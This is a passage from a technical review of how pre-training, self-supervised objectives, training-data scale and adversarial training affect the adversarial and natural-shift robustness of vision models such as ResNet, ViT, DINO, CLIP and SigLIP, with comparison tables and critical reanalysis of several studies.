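| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | +0.6 | Higher |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K improved every architecture's average performance under distribution shift, but it made Swin easier to attack. MoCo v3 pre-training increased resistance to attack but barely changed performance under shift. Pre-training that improves one kind of robustness therefore doesn't reliably improve the other.

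Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about MAE. They say in the main text that it reduces adversarial robustness, especially at large budgets, but in an appendix that it improves the robustness of ViTs. The appendix may contain a mistake, since the sentence contrasts MAE with MoCo v3 but then says that both improve robustness. Both statements could also be right, but for different budgets. At a budget of zero, robustness is the same as clean accuracy, and there the MAE version of ViT-L is about 10 points above the ordinary one. It could stay ahead at tiny budgets and fall behind at larger ones.

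The different starting points also complicate the comparison between ViT and Swin. The ImageNet-21K version of ViT-L has a 10.6-point head start in clean accuracy, which could keep its curve higher at small budgets even if its correctly classified images were no harder to attack. Swin-S has no such head start, so a lower curve means that its images became easier to attack. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by the models' designs. A ViT has fewer built-in assumptions about images, and they think a large dataset therefore teaches it fewer spurious features, which predict the label in training but don't hold in general. ConvNeXt doesn't fit either account well, because it gained little clean accuracy and has strong built-in assumptions, yet ImageNet-21K also made it more robust to attack, according to the appendix.

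None of these effects is large in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues note that the curves for models without adversarial training lie close together, and all of these models are less robust than adversarially trained ones.

### Seven self-supervised objectives on the same images

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) held dataset size constant in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, and evaluated the self-supervised networks by linear probing.

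The seven methods all teach a network to give similar representations to two altered views of an image. A network could do this trivially by giving every image the same representation, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent that:

- SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive. They push the representations of different images apart.
- BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a second, slowly updated copy of itself.
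- SwAV sorts images into clusters and requires both views to fall into the same one.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg stop the components of the representation from duplicating each other.

The table gives average accuracy over all 34 attacks in the study and, separately, accuracy under 20-step PGD at two budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over 34 attacks | PGD at 0.25/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
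| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 0.3% |

Çağatan and colleagues list the two attack budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but they are almost certainly multiples of 1/255. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), Rando, Naimi and colleagues attacked a DINO transformer using PGD with a budget of 0.001, or about 0.25/255, and it kept 56.8% accuracy. The same kind of transformer kept 57.9% in Çağatan and colleagues' tests.

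Çağatan and colleagues write that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. Their figures support this for four of the seven self-supervised models. DINO is about level with the supervised network, and SwAV is worse, both in accuracy under attack and in the share of clean accuracy it loses. SimCLR is less accurate under attack than the supervised network but loses a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy (53% against 55%), because its clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

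The averages combine 34 attacks that differ widely in kind and strength. Eighteen of them compute a new perturbation for each image. These include seven versions of FGSM and PGD, as well as OnePixel, which changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised network with 73% accuracy. They also include the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and leaves every network with less than 0.2% accuracy. The other sixteen attacks are universal. They search for one perturbation to add to every image, which is much harder for the attacker. MoCo v3 leads the supervised network by 6 points on average, with a lead of 2.7 points on the per-image attacks and 9.8 points on the universal ones.

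An average like this is much more lenient than robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the two PGD columns are closer to that measure. At 0.25/255, the objective clearly matters, since three of the self-supervised networks are 7 points ahead of the supervised one and three are about 9 points behind. At 1/255, no network exceeds 1.5%. Any advantage from the objective is therefore limited to changes smaller than one step in pixel value.

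Self-supervised methods may owe their advantage to how they alter training images rather than to their objective, since they usually alter images more heavily than supervised training does. Çağatan and colleagues tested versions of BYOL with different alterations. Standard BYOL lost 48% of its accuracy under attack, while a version without colour distortions lost 55%, the same as the supervised network. Colour distortions could therefore account for BYOL's whole advantage, though removing them also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Training time mattered less, as MoCo v3 lost 48% of its accuracy under attack when trained for 100 passes through the dataset and 46% when trained for 1,000.

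We can also compare the two kinds of robustness for MoCo v3. Its ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 74.6% in both this study and ARES-Bench, so the two groups probably used the same public weights. It scored 7 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 under PGD at 0.25/255, but almost no higher on the natural shifts. Here pre-training improved adversarial robustness more than natural robustness, though only at a perturbation budget so small that the gain has little practical use.

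### Is contrastive learning more vulnerable?

Gupta and others found that contrastive learning makes networks more vulnerable to attack, which Çağatan and colleagues dispute. The contrastive loss works like CLIP's, but with a second view of the image in place of the caption. It makes the representations of an image's two views more alike and pushes each image away from every other image in the batch, which spreads the representations evenly over a sphere. According to Çağatan and colleagues, Gupta and others attribute the vulnerability to this even spread. Intuitively, it leaves little empty space between classes, so a small movement can carry an image into another class. "False negatives" add to the problem, because if a batch contains two photographs of beagles, the loss pushes them apart even though they belong together.

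On this account, contrastive methods should do worst under attack. SimCLR fits this prediction, losing 61% of its accuracy under per-image attacks, compared with 54% to 56% for Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL. But MoCo v3, which is also contrastive, loses only 54%, while the non-contrastive DINO and SwAV lose 64% and 63%. Whether a method is contrastive is evidently a poor guide to how robust the network will be.

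This doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, because MoCo v3 isn't a pure example of contrastive learning. It has a slowly updated copy of the network and an extra prediction layer, both of which BYOL also uses. Çağatan and colleagues themselves suggest that these parts make it robust. Their comparison of three versions of MoCo supports the idea up to a point:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Average over 34 attacks | Share of accuracy lost |
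|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 17.4% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 32.4% | 52% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |

The second version added a multi-layer projection on top of the network, and the third added the prediction layer. Çağatan and colleagues credit these two changes with most of the improvement. The slowly updated copy can't be enough on its own, because the first version also had one. But the second version also used stronger image alterations and the third a larger batch, and no one can separate the effects of these changes using the public weights. All three versions push the representations of different images apart, yet they range from far worse than the supervised network to clearly better. Spreading representations evenly may still do harm, but other parts of the training recipe can evidently outweigh it. A direct test would train the same network with and without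 the push between images, changing nothing else.

### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

Pre-trained networks are usually used for tasks other than ImageNet classification, so Çağatan and colleagues also tested the eight networks on nine smaller classification datasets, including aircraft, flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. With linear probing, the supervised network averaged 74.6% accuracy on clean images and 31.2% under attack, compared with 80.5% and 40.3% for MoCo v3. The networks that lost the most accuracy on ImageNet also tended to lose the most on these datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

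Fine-tuning changed this ranking. For per-image attacks, the rank correlation with the ImageNet results fell to 0.12, and the gap between self-supervised and supervised networks narrowed considerably. In an extreme example, CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 0.25/255, SwAV went from the weakest network with a linear classifier (19.4%) to the strongest after fine-tuning (79.9%), while the supervised network went from strongest (42.8%) to weakest (62.3%). Vulnerability to universal perturbations was more persistent, with a rank correlation of 0.88 after fine-tuning.

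Fine-tuning may have this effect because much of the vulnerability arises in the final classifier. To investigate, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far an attack turns the class scores $l$ with how far it turns the features $f$ that the classifier receives:

$$D = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(1-\cos(l,\,l_{adv})\big)}{\mathrm{mean}\big(1-\cos(f,\,f_{adv})\big)}.$$

A $D$ above 1 means the classifier amplifies the change in direction. With linear probing on CIFAR-10, SwAV has a $D$ of 3.1 and loses 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR has a $D$ of 1.5 and loses 58%. Across the eight networks, $D$ and a similar ratio for the size of the change explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss under linear probing, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. These results are only suggestive, because with eight networks, two random predictors would explain about 29% of the variation on average. They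 also cover only single-step FGSM.

In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the choice of pre-training hardly mattered under attack. Segmentation is usually scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, networks with frozen weights scored 74 to 78 on clean images and 16 to 21 under attack, with the supervised network slightly behind the rest. When Çağatan and colleagues trained the whole network, the supervised one scored highest under attack (18.7, against 12.0 to 16.7). But this comparison isn't controlled, because they took the supervised network already trained from a software library after failing to reproduce its training. They suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module on top of the pre-trained network.

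The object detection results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. With frozen networks on INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset, SimCLR and VICReg were less precise under attack than the supervised network. But on the larger COCO dataset, all seven self-supervised networks beat the supervised one, with mean average precision of 12.8 to 18.8 against its 12.3. They also beat it on INRIA Person when the whole network was trainable. The advantage of self-supervision nearly disappears in segmentation but remains in two of the three detection experiments.

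### DINO on a vision transformer

The ranking of objectives also depends on the architecture. With a ResNet-50, DINO kept 25.7% accuracy under PGD at 0.25/255, the lowest of the seven methods. With a small vision transformer of similar size, it kept 51.0%. MoCo v3 instead kept less accuracy with the transformer (33.4%) than with the ResNet (42.4%). These figures are more trustworthy than the averages over all 34 attacks, because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several universal attacks from convolutional networks to transformers. Some of the adapted attacks barely lowered the transformers' accuracy, while another reduced every transformer to 0.1%.

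Their study has no supervised transformer for comparison, but Rando and colleagues compared DINO and supervised versions of ViT-B/16 on 3,000 validation images.

| Attack | Budget | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9% | 80.2% |
| FGSM | 0.001 (0.25/255) | 58.9% | 55.1% |
| PGD | 0.001 (0.25/255) | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| FGSM | 0.03 (about 8/255) | 1.8% | 17.3% |
| PGD | 0.03 (about 8/255) | 0.0% | 0.7% |

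As with MoCo v3, DINO has an advantage over the supervised network only at very small perturbation budgets. Under PGD at 0.25/255, DINO led by 9 points despite its lower clean accuracy, a gap far too large to be sampling error with 3,000 images. Rando and colleagues conclude that DINO makes no significant difference to robustness, which is certainly true at 8/255 under PGD, where both networks fail on almost every image. The supervised network's better FGSM score at 8/255 is weak evidence of greater robustness, because the stronger PGD attack finds a successful perturbation for nearly all the same images.

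The supervised ViT-B/16 may have been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, as its counterpart in RoZ probably was. If so, DINO's lead at 0.25/255 is more impressive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training objective.

DINO may also make transfer attacks easier. Rando and colleagues computed perturbations on the DINO ViT-B/16 using PGD at 0.03. These reduced the accuracy of the supervised ViT-B/16 to 31.4% and that of a smaller DINO transformer to 5.2%. Perturbations computed on the supervised ViT-B/16 left the DINO ViT-B/16 with 47.8% accuracy. A public DINO network is therefore a good substitute for the target when preparing an attack, particularly if the target system is built on another DINO network.

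In the small DINO transformer, the representations of attacked images stay close to those of their true class but can still be distinguished from those of clean images. A new classifier on the frozen features could therefore learn to handle a fixed set of attacked images well. When attacks adapted to the new classifier, training the classifier alone worked only at low attack budgets, which suggests that the features themselves limit robustness. Kowalczuk and others, cited by Çağatan and colleagues, evaluated self-supervised encoders on several tasks and likewise concluded that the encoders need to be more robust.

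### Self-supervised models under natural variation

Evidence on natural robustness is less favourable to self-supervision. According to Çağatan and colleagues, Chhipa and others found that the performance of self-supervised representations is clearly related to the severity of shifts and corruptions. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) directly compared self-supervised and supervised networks.

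Ibrahim and colleagues placed 3D models of objects from 54 categories in front of photographic backgrounds and varied the pose, size, position, lighting colour and background to make about 7 million images. These rendered scenes aren't strictly a natural shift, but they allowed the researchers to change one factor at a time. In the basic test, they trained each network, by linear probing or fine-tuning, on objects in a standard setting, such as upright. They then tested it on new objects and measured how many points of accuracy it lost when one factor changed. The table averages these losses over the five factors.

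| Network | Pre-training | Accuracy in standard setting, fine-tuned | Average loss, linear probing (points) | Average loss, fine-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.0% | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 83.0% | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K labels | 86.7% | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 84.4% | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| ViT | iBOT, ImageNet | 84.8% | 23.6 | 22.3 |
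| ViT | MAE | 73.3% | 7.2 | 30.5 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K labels | 84.4% | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| ViT | iBOT, ImageNet-21K | 85.6% | 24.6 | 17.1 |

In every fine-tuned comparison, self-supervised pre-training led to larger accuracy losses than supervised pre-training on the same ImageNet images. SimCLR lost 4 points more than the supervised ResNet-50, and iBOT, a self-supervised method for transformers, lost about 6 more than the supervised ViT. MAE lost only 7.2 points under linear probing, but this doesn't indicate robustness because it started from just 21% accuracy in the standard setting.

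The comparison for the ViTs may be somewhat unfair to self-supervision. The supervised ViT listed under "ImageNet labels" may have been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K before a final round of training on ImageNet, since it came from a group that also supplied two of the study's ImageNet-21K networks. The ResNet-50 comparison doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.

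The study has four pairs of networks that differ in whether they were pre-trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K. The larger dataset reduced the average loss by about 2.7 points after fine-tuning and 2.8 after linear probing, but the effect varied between networks. For iBOT, it reduced the loss by 5 points after fine-tuning but increased it by 1 after linear probing. For ResNet-50, it reduced the loss by almost 6 points after linear probing and made no real difference after fine-tuning.

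The MAE results seem to conflict with ARES-Bench, where MAE raised ViT-L's shifted average by 21 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a fine-tuned MAE lost 45 points when the background changed, against an average of 19 for the other models. They suggest that filling in missing patches makes a network sensitive to backgrounds, position and lighting. Differences in the baselines and fine-tuning data may explain the conflict. In ARES-Bench, MAE improved on a ViT that had learned ImageNet badly, and was fine-tuned on 1.3 million varied photographs. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the ViT used for comparison was strong, and the networks learned from at most 50 objects per category, probably too few to make MAE's features robust enough to background changes.

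Ibrahim and colleagues then added variation to the training images. This reduced the losses, but a large gap remained when half the images varied in pose or size. The benefit of varying some categories carried over only to very similar ones. If the same holds for photographs, a network needs training images of many kinds of object in many settings, which a new training task on the same 1.3 million images can't provide.

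## Training sets from one million to 22 billion images

Studies that compare ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K cover about an elevenfold increase in training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cover a far wider range in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, testing 36 public models trained on, by their count, 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They conclude that more data makes models slightly more robust to adversarial attack. But none of their attacks is optimized to make a particular model fail, so their results are mostly evidence about corruptions and other shifts.

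### The models and the alterations

The table uses the paper's own labels for how the models learned.

| Type of training | Models | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50, YOLO11m, Swin-L | 1.2 million |
| Supervised | Four ViTs, SwinV2-L, ConvNeXt-L | 14 million |
| Self-supervised | MAE, DINO, one BEiTv2 | 1.2 million |
| Self-supervised | Two BEiTs, one BEiTv2 | 14 million |
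| Self-supervised | Four sizes of DINOv2 | 142 million |
| Self-supervised | PaliGemma | 22.3 billion |
| Contrastive | Twelve CLIP models | 400 million to 5 billion |
| Contrastive | Two SigLIP and two SigLIP 2 models | 22 billion |

DINOv2 is Meta's successor to DINO. BEiT, like MAE, learns by predicting hidden parts of an image. SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not. Some of the category labels are imprecise. For example, PaliGemma is a vision-language model that learned partly from captions, and the BEiT models also trained on class labels.

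The figure of 22 billion images is probably wrong. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes WebLI, the dataset behind these models, as 10 billion images and 12 billion texts, which add up to 22 billion. The error would hardly affect the analysis, which uses the logarithm of dataset size.

Zimmerli and colleagues altered the images in 24 ways, which they group into six categories of "attack":

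- Random perturbations shift the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount.
- GeometricMasksV1 lays semi-transparent circles over the image, at four opacities.
- GeometricMasksV2 overlays grids of nested polygons, in seven versions.
- COCO Objects cuts out the main object and pastes it onto a black background or one of two noise patterns.
- ImageNet-C has 19 corruptions here instead of the usual 15.
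- ImageNet-R is the usual set of artistic renditions.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that become wrong after the change. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the paper estimates it from accuracy on clean and altered images, as (clean − altered) / clean. This formula doesn't account for images that the model classifies correctly only after the change, and on the other categories it underestimated the rate by about 3 points on average.

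### Fixed alterations, not adversarial attacks

All six categories are the same for every model, apart from random variation in colour and brightness. The paper calls this a black-box threat model, but the attacker learns nothing from the model's outputs, unlike in a black-box attack such as NES. There is no perturbation budget, and the strongest masks are plainly visible. In this report's terms, ImageNet-R is a natural shift and the other five categories are synthetic shifts. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

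Their worst-case analysis comes closest to a search. It picks the most damaging of the 11 masks for each model, but uses that mask for the whole dataset instead of picking one for each image. Under its most damaging mask, the largest DINOv2 misclassifies 26.6% of the images it had classified correctly, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 misclassifies 95.5%. This large difference in resistance to masks doesn't establish whether DINOv2 would withstand PGD at 1/255.

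Training a network to handle a fixed alteration is also fairly easy. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, one of the strongest masks reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 26.2% accuracy. After three passes through ImageNet with a different, fainter mask on half the images, the same network scored 87.2%, compared with an average of 93.3% for six human participants. The paper calls this training adversarial fine-tuning, but it is data augmentation with a fixed pattern, and the benefit transferred poorly to masks in new colours.

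### What the fitted line predicts

Averaged over the six categories, the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) follows the fitted line

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

For a model trained on 142 million images, the line predicts $55.53 - 3.16 \times 8.15$, or 29.8%. With ten times as many images, the logarithm rises by one and the prediction falls to 26.6%. Of every 1,000 images the model classified correctly at first, the alterations would make it misclassify 266 instead of 298.

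The four DINOv2 models show how rough this prediction is. All are listed with the same 142 million images, so the line predicts 29.8% for each, but their actual rates range from 32.6% for the smallest model to 10.3% for the largest. The table compares selected models, with the overall average recomputed from the six category averages.

| Model | Training images | Circle masks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Average of all six |
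|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.4% | 39.3% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 9.5% | 16.4% | 29.7% | 16.8% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 142 million | 60.2% | 28.3% | 40.7% | 32.6% |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 million | 13.4% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million | 69.2% | 35.6% | 26.7% | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 400 million | 51.9% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 26.5% |
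| SigLIP, base size | 22 billion | 44.3% | 37.5% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| SigLIP, So400m | 22 billion | 40.4% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 18.8% |

Larger models usually have larger training sets, and in this sample the correlation between the two is 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

Ten times as much data now lowers the success rate by only half a point, while doubling the number of parameters lowers it by 3.8 points. According to this fit, nearly all of the apparent benefit of more data came from using larger datasets to train larger models.

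The second equation uses parameter counts for CLIP and SigLIP that include the text encoder, which doesn't make the image features more robust. The paper lists the base SigLIP at 203 million parameters and the base SigLIP 2 at 375 million, although both have the same image architecture with about 86 million parameters. The paper also transforms the two variables with principal component analysis before fitting. If the fit keeps both components, this is equivalent to ordinary regression and can't separate the effects of the two variables any better.

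### Is it the amount of data?

Every model trained on more than 142 million images also learned from text, while the smaller datasets contain no captions. The CLIP models are zero-shot classifiers, whereas the models from the smaller datasets have classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Architecture and input resolution vary too. With only 36 models, a line fitted against dataset size can't separate the effects of all these differences.

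In separate lines fitted to the paper's per-model results, the success rate on ImageNet-R, the paper's only natural shift, falls by about 11.3 points for every tenfold increase in data. On the other five categories, which are synthetic alterations, it falls by only about 1.5 points on average. ImageNet-R accounts for about 60% of the overall slope, so the paper's strongest evidence that data helps comes from the natural shift. Zimmerli and colleagues notice the steeper trend and suggest that large training sets already contain some artistic renditions.

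Individual models also have a large influence on the overall slope. MAE has the highest success rate, at 65.8%, and one of the smallest training sets, and removing it reduces the slope from 3.2 points to about 2.2. But MAE was tested by linear probing, which suits it badly, and its clean accuracy was only 52.3%, against about 85% for the fine-tuned MAE in ARES-Bench. Swin-L has the opposite effect, because it resists the alterations well despite supposedly having seen only 1.2 million images. Its clean accuracy of 86.6% suggests that it was actually pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

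Two pairs of CLIP models come much closer to isolating the effect of the amount of data. Going from 413 million to 2 billion LAION images lowered the alterations' average success rate against a ViT-B/32 from 41.9% to 40.2%. For a ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP, another public collection of captioned images, going from 400 million to 2.5 billion lowered it from 27.1% to 24.3%. The reductions are about 2.5 and 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the slope of the first equation and well above the half point given by the second. More data of the same kind probably helps a little against fixed alterations. But clean accuracy also rose in both pairs, by 4.3 and 1.9 points, so some of the benefit may come from better classification.

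The success rates for SigLIP 2 need particular caution because the So400m version has a clean accuracy of 74.1% in this study, while Tschannen and colleagues report 84.1% for the same size and resolution. The success rate counts only images that the model gets right before the change. If a poor set-up makes the model miss the harder images, the remaining ones are easier and the model looks more robust than it is.

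### Curated data

Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's low success rates to its carefully selected training images, and conclude that data quality can matter more than quantity. DINOv2 beats models trained on far more data on average, but not on ImageNet-R, where the largest DINOv2 has a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 5.1% for SigLIP So400m and 6.3% for the best CLIP model. Its average lead comes from the masks, pasted objects, colour changes and corruptions.

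The study can't show that curation caused this lead, because it has no DINOv2 trained on unselected images. In *DINOv3*, a later paper from Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) make that comparison for the next model in the series. They started with about 17 billion Instagram images and selected training images in two ways. Clustering groups similar images, then samples evenly from the groups so common subjects don't dominate. Retrieval finds images similar to those in chosen datasets, much as in DINOv2. They trained a model on each version of the data for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the usual schedule.

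| Training data | ImageNet, linear probing | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected images | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Retrieval | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Clustering added 2.0 points on ObjectNet and only 0.6 on ImageNet, while retrieval added 0.4 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet. This makes sense if balanced coverage prepares a model for unusual views, while images resembling a benchmark mainly help on that benchmark. The full mixture, which also includes public datasets such as ImageNet itself, improved both scores by about 2.5 points. These are small differences between single training runs, but they suggest that "quality" is too vague a term, since both methods improve the data but only clustering clearly improved accuracy under natural shift.

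Filtering can also remove useful examples. A neural network selected the image-text pairs in the DFN dataset, and according to Tschannen and colleagues, that network was fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion DFN pairs has the highest clean accuracy of the study's six ViT-L/14 CLIP models, at 78.9%. But the most opaque circles cause it to misclassify 87.7% of images, the highest rate of the six. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may discard pictures of partly hidden objects.

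A small training set can be enough if a robust model supplies the training targets. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained new networks to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million ImageNet images. The ViT-L version scored 73.9% on ImageNet-R, against 74.6% for DINOv2's own ViT-L, and 59.8% against 59.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. It did slightly better on ImageNet-C but worse on ImageNet-A, with 68.7% against 71.4%. This approach still depends on a large dataset, because DINOv2 itself learned from 142 million images. The number of images a network has seen is therefore a poor measure of the data it depends on. This is also true of the smaller DINOv2 models, which learned from the largest one.

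### How far common perturbations move an embedding

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured robustness without using a classifier. They looked at how far an image's embedding, the vector that the encoder produces, moves under ordinary edits such as JPEG compression or blurring. Let $f$ be an encoder whose embeddings all have length 1, and let $P(x,k)$ be image $x$ after an edit of strength $k$. The DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions:

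$$R(x) = \min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \big\|f(P(x,k)) - c\big\|_2.$$

A value of 0 means the edit doesn't move the embedding. The value reaches its maximum of 1 when the embeddings spread out evenly around the centre of the sphere. The researchers used five evenly spaced strengths for each edit.

One study tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders with nine kinds of image edit. It measured an average radius for each encoder, and a larger radius means lower robustness. Larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones. ViT-L/14 had a larger radius than ViT-B/16 for every edit and dataset, and the larger ResNet was less robust than the smaller one in all but a few cases. In DINOv2, the larger model was consistently more robust. Neither family was more robust overall. On ImageNet images, DINOv2's ViT-L/14 had a smaller radius than CLIP's under JPEG compression (0.038 versus 0.084) but a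 larger one under defocus blur (0.146 versus 0.108).

The CLIP result seems to contradict Zimmerli and colleagues, who found a much lower success rate on ImageNet-C for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (24.8%) than for its ViT-B/32 (35.6%). The two studies compare different pairs of models, but the larger difference is in what they measure. An embedding can move a long way without changing the predicted class, so a larger encoder might record more about how blurred an image is and still separate the classes better. Distances in two encoders' embedding spaces also may not be comparable, since one encoder may use only a small part of the sphere.

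Liu, Jiang and colleagues did find that within a single model, CLIP's ViT-L/14, the average radius of an edit had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss of ImageNet accuracy. But they gave classification results for only one model from each family, so they didn't test whether larger CLIP models lose more accuracy. The losses were modest, ranging from 1.1 to 9.4 points for CLIP's ViT-L/14, depending on the edit, and from 0.2 to 4.4 for the largest DINOv2. The study includes no adversarial attacks.

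### Natural-shift scores of current encoders

Developers of newer encoders still report results on the natural-shift datasets. The table gives zero-shot scores from Tschannen and colleagues. It also gives each model's predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy, calculated from its clean accuracy using the line fitted by Recht and colleagues.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNetV2, predicted | ObjectNet |
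|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 61.9% | 55.6% | 55.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 78.2% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16, 256 pixels | 82.5% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 83.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16, 384 pixels | 85.0% | 79.8% | 74.2% | 88.0% |

The largest SigLIP 2 is almost 11 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than CLIP's ViT-L/14. But both are 5 to 6 points above the line, so higher clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of the gain. By this rough measure, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 has hardly changed since the original CLIP, despite a training set about 25 times as large. The gain on ObjectNet is bigger, at 18 points for a 9.5-point rise in clean accuracy. We would need a trend line for ObjectNet's own classes to tell whether that is more than clean accuracy predicts.

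*Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents another Meta model trained on images and text, reports an average accuracy of 86.6 for "zero-shot ImageNet robustness". Higher clean accuracy could also raise this average. DINOv3's ObjectNet score of 72.8% in the data comparison comes from a shortened run and isn't comparable with the zero-shot scores in the table.

None of the three papers reports adversarial robustness as a main result. The introduction to *DINOv3* describes self-supervised models as robust to distribution shift but doesn't mention adversarial attacks, and the main experiments in *SigLIP 2* don't include any.

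## Extra data and pre-training combined with adversarial training

Most of the networks compared so far learned from images that nobody had attacked, and extra pre-training gave them at best a slight resistance to attack. Extra data helps much more when training itself includes attacks. Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

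The inner maximization is the attack, which researchers approximate with a few steps of PGD on each batch. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Adversarial training overfits badly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it had generalized well in the ordinary sense.

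CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may therefore be enough for an accurate classifier but too few for a robust one. To see whether such a gap can exist, Schmidt and colleagues worked out how many examples each kind of classifier needs in a simple model. A label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the example has $d$ features drawn from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star, \sigma^2 I).$$

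The two classes are round clouds of points centred on $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$, and the learner doesn't know $\theta^\star$. The length of $\theta^\star$ is $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so a typical feature has a mean of magnitude about 1. The noise $\sigma$ in each feature is on the order of $d^{1/4}$, so with 10,000 features it can be roughly ten times as large as the signal.

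One example is still enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses $w = yx$ as its estimate of $\theta^\star$ and classifies new points by the sign of $w \cdot x$. This estimate is poor for each feature, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier sums over the features. With high probability, the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. The most damaging change moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, or $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights are mostly noise, so their sizes add up to roughly $d\sigma \approx d^{5/4}$, while the signal in the score is only about $d$. The attack therefore succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, and the attack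 stops working when $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a robust classifier needs ten times as many examples when there are a hundred times as many features, while an ordinary classifier still needs only one example.

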